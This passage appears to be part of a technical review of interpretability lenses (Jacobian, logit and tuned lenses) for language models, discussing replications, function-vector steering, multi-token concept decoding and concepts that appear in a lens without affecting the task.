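The later agreement between the Jacobian lens and the logit lens is weak evidence that both are right, because the two have to become more alike as fewer layers remain and the Jacobian gets closer to the identity matrix. The tuned lens is more informative here because its translator could also have stayed near the identity in these layers, yet its readings still differed from both of the others. Something it learned in training kept the eventual output at the top of its readings.

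*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives a more favourable assessment of the tuned lens. Steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Using tuned lenses trained on versions of Pythia, Qwen and Gemma with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, the paper found that the logit lens was better at predicting which layer to steer, but the tuned lens was more informative about when a concept first emerges. Both findings could arise because a translator shows a concept before the model has computed it, so that the concept seems to emerge at a layer where there is not yet anything to steer. They could also arise if the concept is stored in different coordinates, since the paper's steering method works through the unembedding.

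### Replications on other models

The beginner whose GPT-2 experiment found a constant score for each token also compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens, and called the result a failed replication. On 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, the beginner reported that the Jacobian lens did better at one of 23 layers, but the median ranks given for that layer were 220 for the logit lens and 221 for the Jacobian lens, which would put the logit lens ahead there too. Refitting the Jacobian lens for GPT-2 Small on 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't change the outcome.

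This part of the result agrees with the original paper, where the Jacobian lens was also worse than the logit lens at matching the next token. The experiment's second test is harder to reconcile with that paper. The Jacobian lens averages over later positions, so it should be good at anticipating tokens further ahead. But in GPT-2 Small, it gave the tokens one to five places ahead a probability about 3,000 to 8,000 times lower than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 Medium, the probability was about 140 times lower for the nearest token and 1,450 times lower for the furthest. The author says the gap widens with model size, but by these figures it shrinks.

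Neither test looked for intermediate concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. How the Jacobian weights different directions may also matter. In a separate test on GPT-2 Medium, an engineer found that a few directions dominated the matrix and favoured punctuation and grammar. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix improved agreement with the next token at every layer, and at layer 12 the adjusted lens slightly outperformed the logit lens (0.294 against 0.275).

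Results for Minerva-7B are milder and in the other direction. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched for prompts where the model suppressed a target word that was visible inside it. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, the Jacobian lens detected 25 such prompts and the logit lens detected 21. The Jacobian lens also detected more in each of the three other ranges of layers, by at most four prompts. For a question about the Mona Lisa, it showed the names of competing painters at 16% of the depth, where the logit lens showed nothing related. From 64% onwards, the two lenses' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

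An outside researcher who wrote a public review at Anthropic's request reproduced several of the original findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts to compute the matrices. The reviewer explains the advantage over trained lenses much as the spider illustration does. Regression finds what usually accompanies a concept by the final layer, whereas a derivative shows the effect of slightly more of that concept in an arbitrary text. (The review describes the tuned lens as a regression between hidden states, which is really Yom Din and colleagues' method, but the argument applies to both.)

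The reviewer considers another way a lens or a swap could seem to reveal a step that isn't there. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. A model could then compute "France" and "capital" separately and add them, without naming the country before looking up its capital. An affine lens could do the same. The reviewer finds this explanation unlikely, and the earlier effect of intermediate swaps in Claude counts against it. But on some prompts in Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate, so the evidence for separate steps is weaker there.

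According to the review, versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the measured gain in recovering intermediate steps therefore comes from including words the model may output later, rather than from correcting the coordinates. The reviewer expects false positives and recommends using the lens more to suggest hypotheses than to confirm them.

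### Function vectors that steer but do not decode

A hidden state can also determine an answer that can't be decoded from it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. To get one, he took the average hidden state at the last token of prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for prompts without them. Adding this vector to a new prompt's hidden state can make the model perform a task such as giving an antonym or naming a capital city. He tested 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

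Nadaf counted a task as decodable if the right token was among the logit lens's top ten in more than 10% of cases at some layer, and as steerable if adding the vector gave more than 10% accuracy. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both, and 10 were steerable but not decodable. With base Llama and capital cities, adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, but the logit lens found the right token in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer.

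Some of this gap may come from the scoring. When Nadaf scored steering, he accepted an answer anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but when he scored the lens, he checked only the answer's first token. The 5.6% is from layer 32, the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's actual output, so the model itself rarely favoured the expected token on those prompts, which had no vector added. After steering, the lens reading for capitals still peaked at 7.8%. If the search for that peak included the last layer, the model must usually have begun its answers with some other token, even though it was right 88% of the time.

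The result varied by model. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for the colours of objects raised the logit lens's success from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama and Gemma, the vectors barely changed the readings on the tasks that had been steerable but not decodable.

Nadaf then checked whether a trained lens would find the missing answers. In this part of the study, he counted 14 steerable tasks that the logit lens couldn't decode. The trained lens raised only one of them above the 10% threshold, from 4.7% to 12.8%. On the other 13, readability fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). Layers that needed larger corrections tended to lose more readability. Nadaf suggests that the corrections mainly fit the parts of the final state that vary most, and that those parts have little to do with the answer.

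However, this lens is much weaker than a standard tuned lens. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own factor and adds a constant:

translated h_i = (1 + δ_i) · h_i + b_i

Nadaf's lens uses a diagonal matrix, so it can't move information from one dimension to another, as the quarter-turn in the earlier two-number example requires. Nadaf presents the result as ruling out a rotated or scaled coordinate frame, but the experiment tests only scaling and shifting. Rotation accounted for most of the early drift in Oskin's model, and a full matrix might recover some of the 13 answers that Nadaf's lens missed. Nadaf also trained the lens to match the final hidden state by squared error, whereas the standard tuned lens is trained to match the output distribution.

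In another test, a small neural network with one hidden layer recovered the answer in five of the original 10 cases. When the answer was the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the right token was among the network's top ten 91.2% of the time, compared with 8.1% for either lens and 34.6% for a control network trained on shuffled labels. Nadaf concludes that the model encodes these answers nonlinearly. But the small network can also rotate a hidden state, so the missing step may have been linear. It can also compute an exclusive-or, which an affine lens can't, so it is more able to work out an answer that the model hasn't reached.

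The function vectors themselves are stronger evidence that some content doesn't resemble an answer. Even those that gave over 90% accuracy decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, only 1.8% of their top 50 tokens were correct outputs under the logit lens and 2.3% under the tuned lens. Nadaf infers that a function vector represents an instruction to perform a task. If so, it can determine the answer many layers before any hidden state contains it, and neither lens will show the answer at those layers.

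### Concepts longer than one token

All three lenses rank single tokens from the model's vocabulary, and many concepts take more than one. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to represent the concept of a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". At layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" would have the same sum.

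The Concept Lens method first takes high-ranked tokens as possible first words and has the model complete each one into a phrase, with the original prompt in its context. It then puts each phrase into a fixed text, records the hidden states that follow, and compares them with the original state. This second stage is needed because the model could produce a phrase such as "black hole" by solving the prompt again, even if the original state didn't contain the concept.

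On 2,400 prompts in each of five models, the method ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time when it started from the Jacobian lens, compared with 21.7% for an existing method that needs a list of phrases prepared in advance. Most of the new method's failures occurred because the right phrase was never among the candidates. When Gong and colleagues added the phrase by hand, the success rate rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and the lens. The hidden states therefore often held enough information to pick out the phrase, even where a list of single tokens didn't lead to it.

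### Visible concepts that a task does not use

A word can also appear in a lens without affecting the task. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in languages such as Spanish, the name of the language appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text, or detect a switch to another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the answers in the first two tasks. It had almost no effect on the other two, and the model continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

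A model can also use information that the Jacobian lens doesn't show. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke each line at roughly the right column, which requires some record of the line's length. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model instead had to state a line's length, numbers appeared at 20 positions in one example, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.
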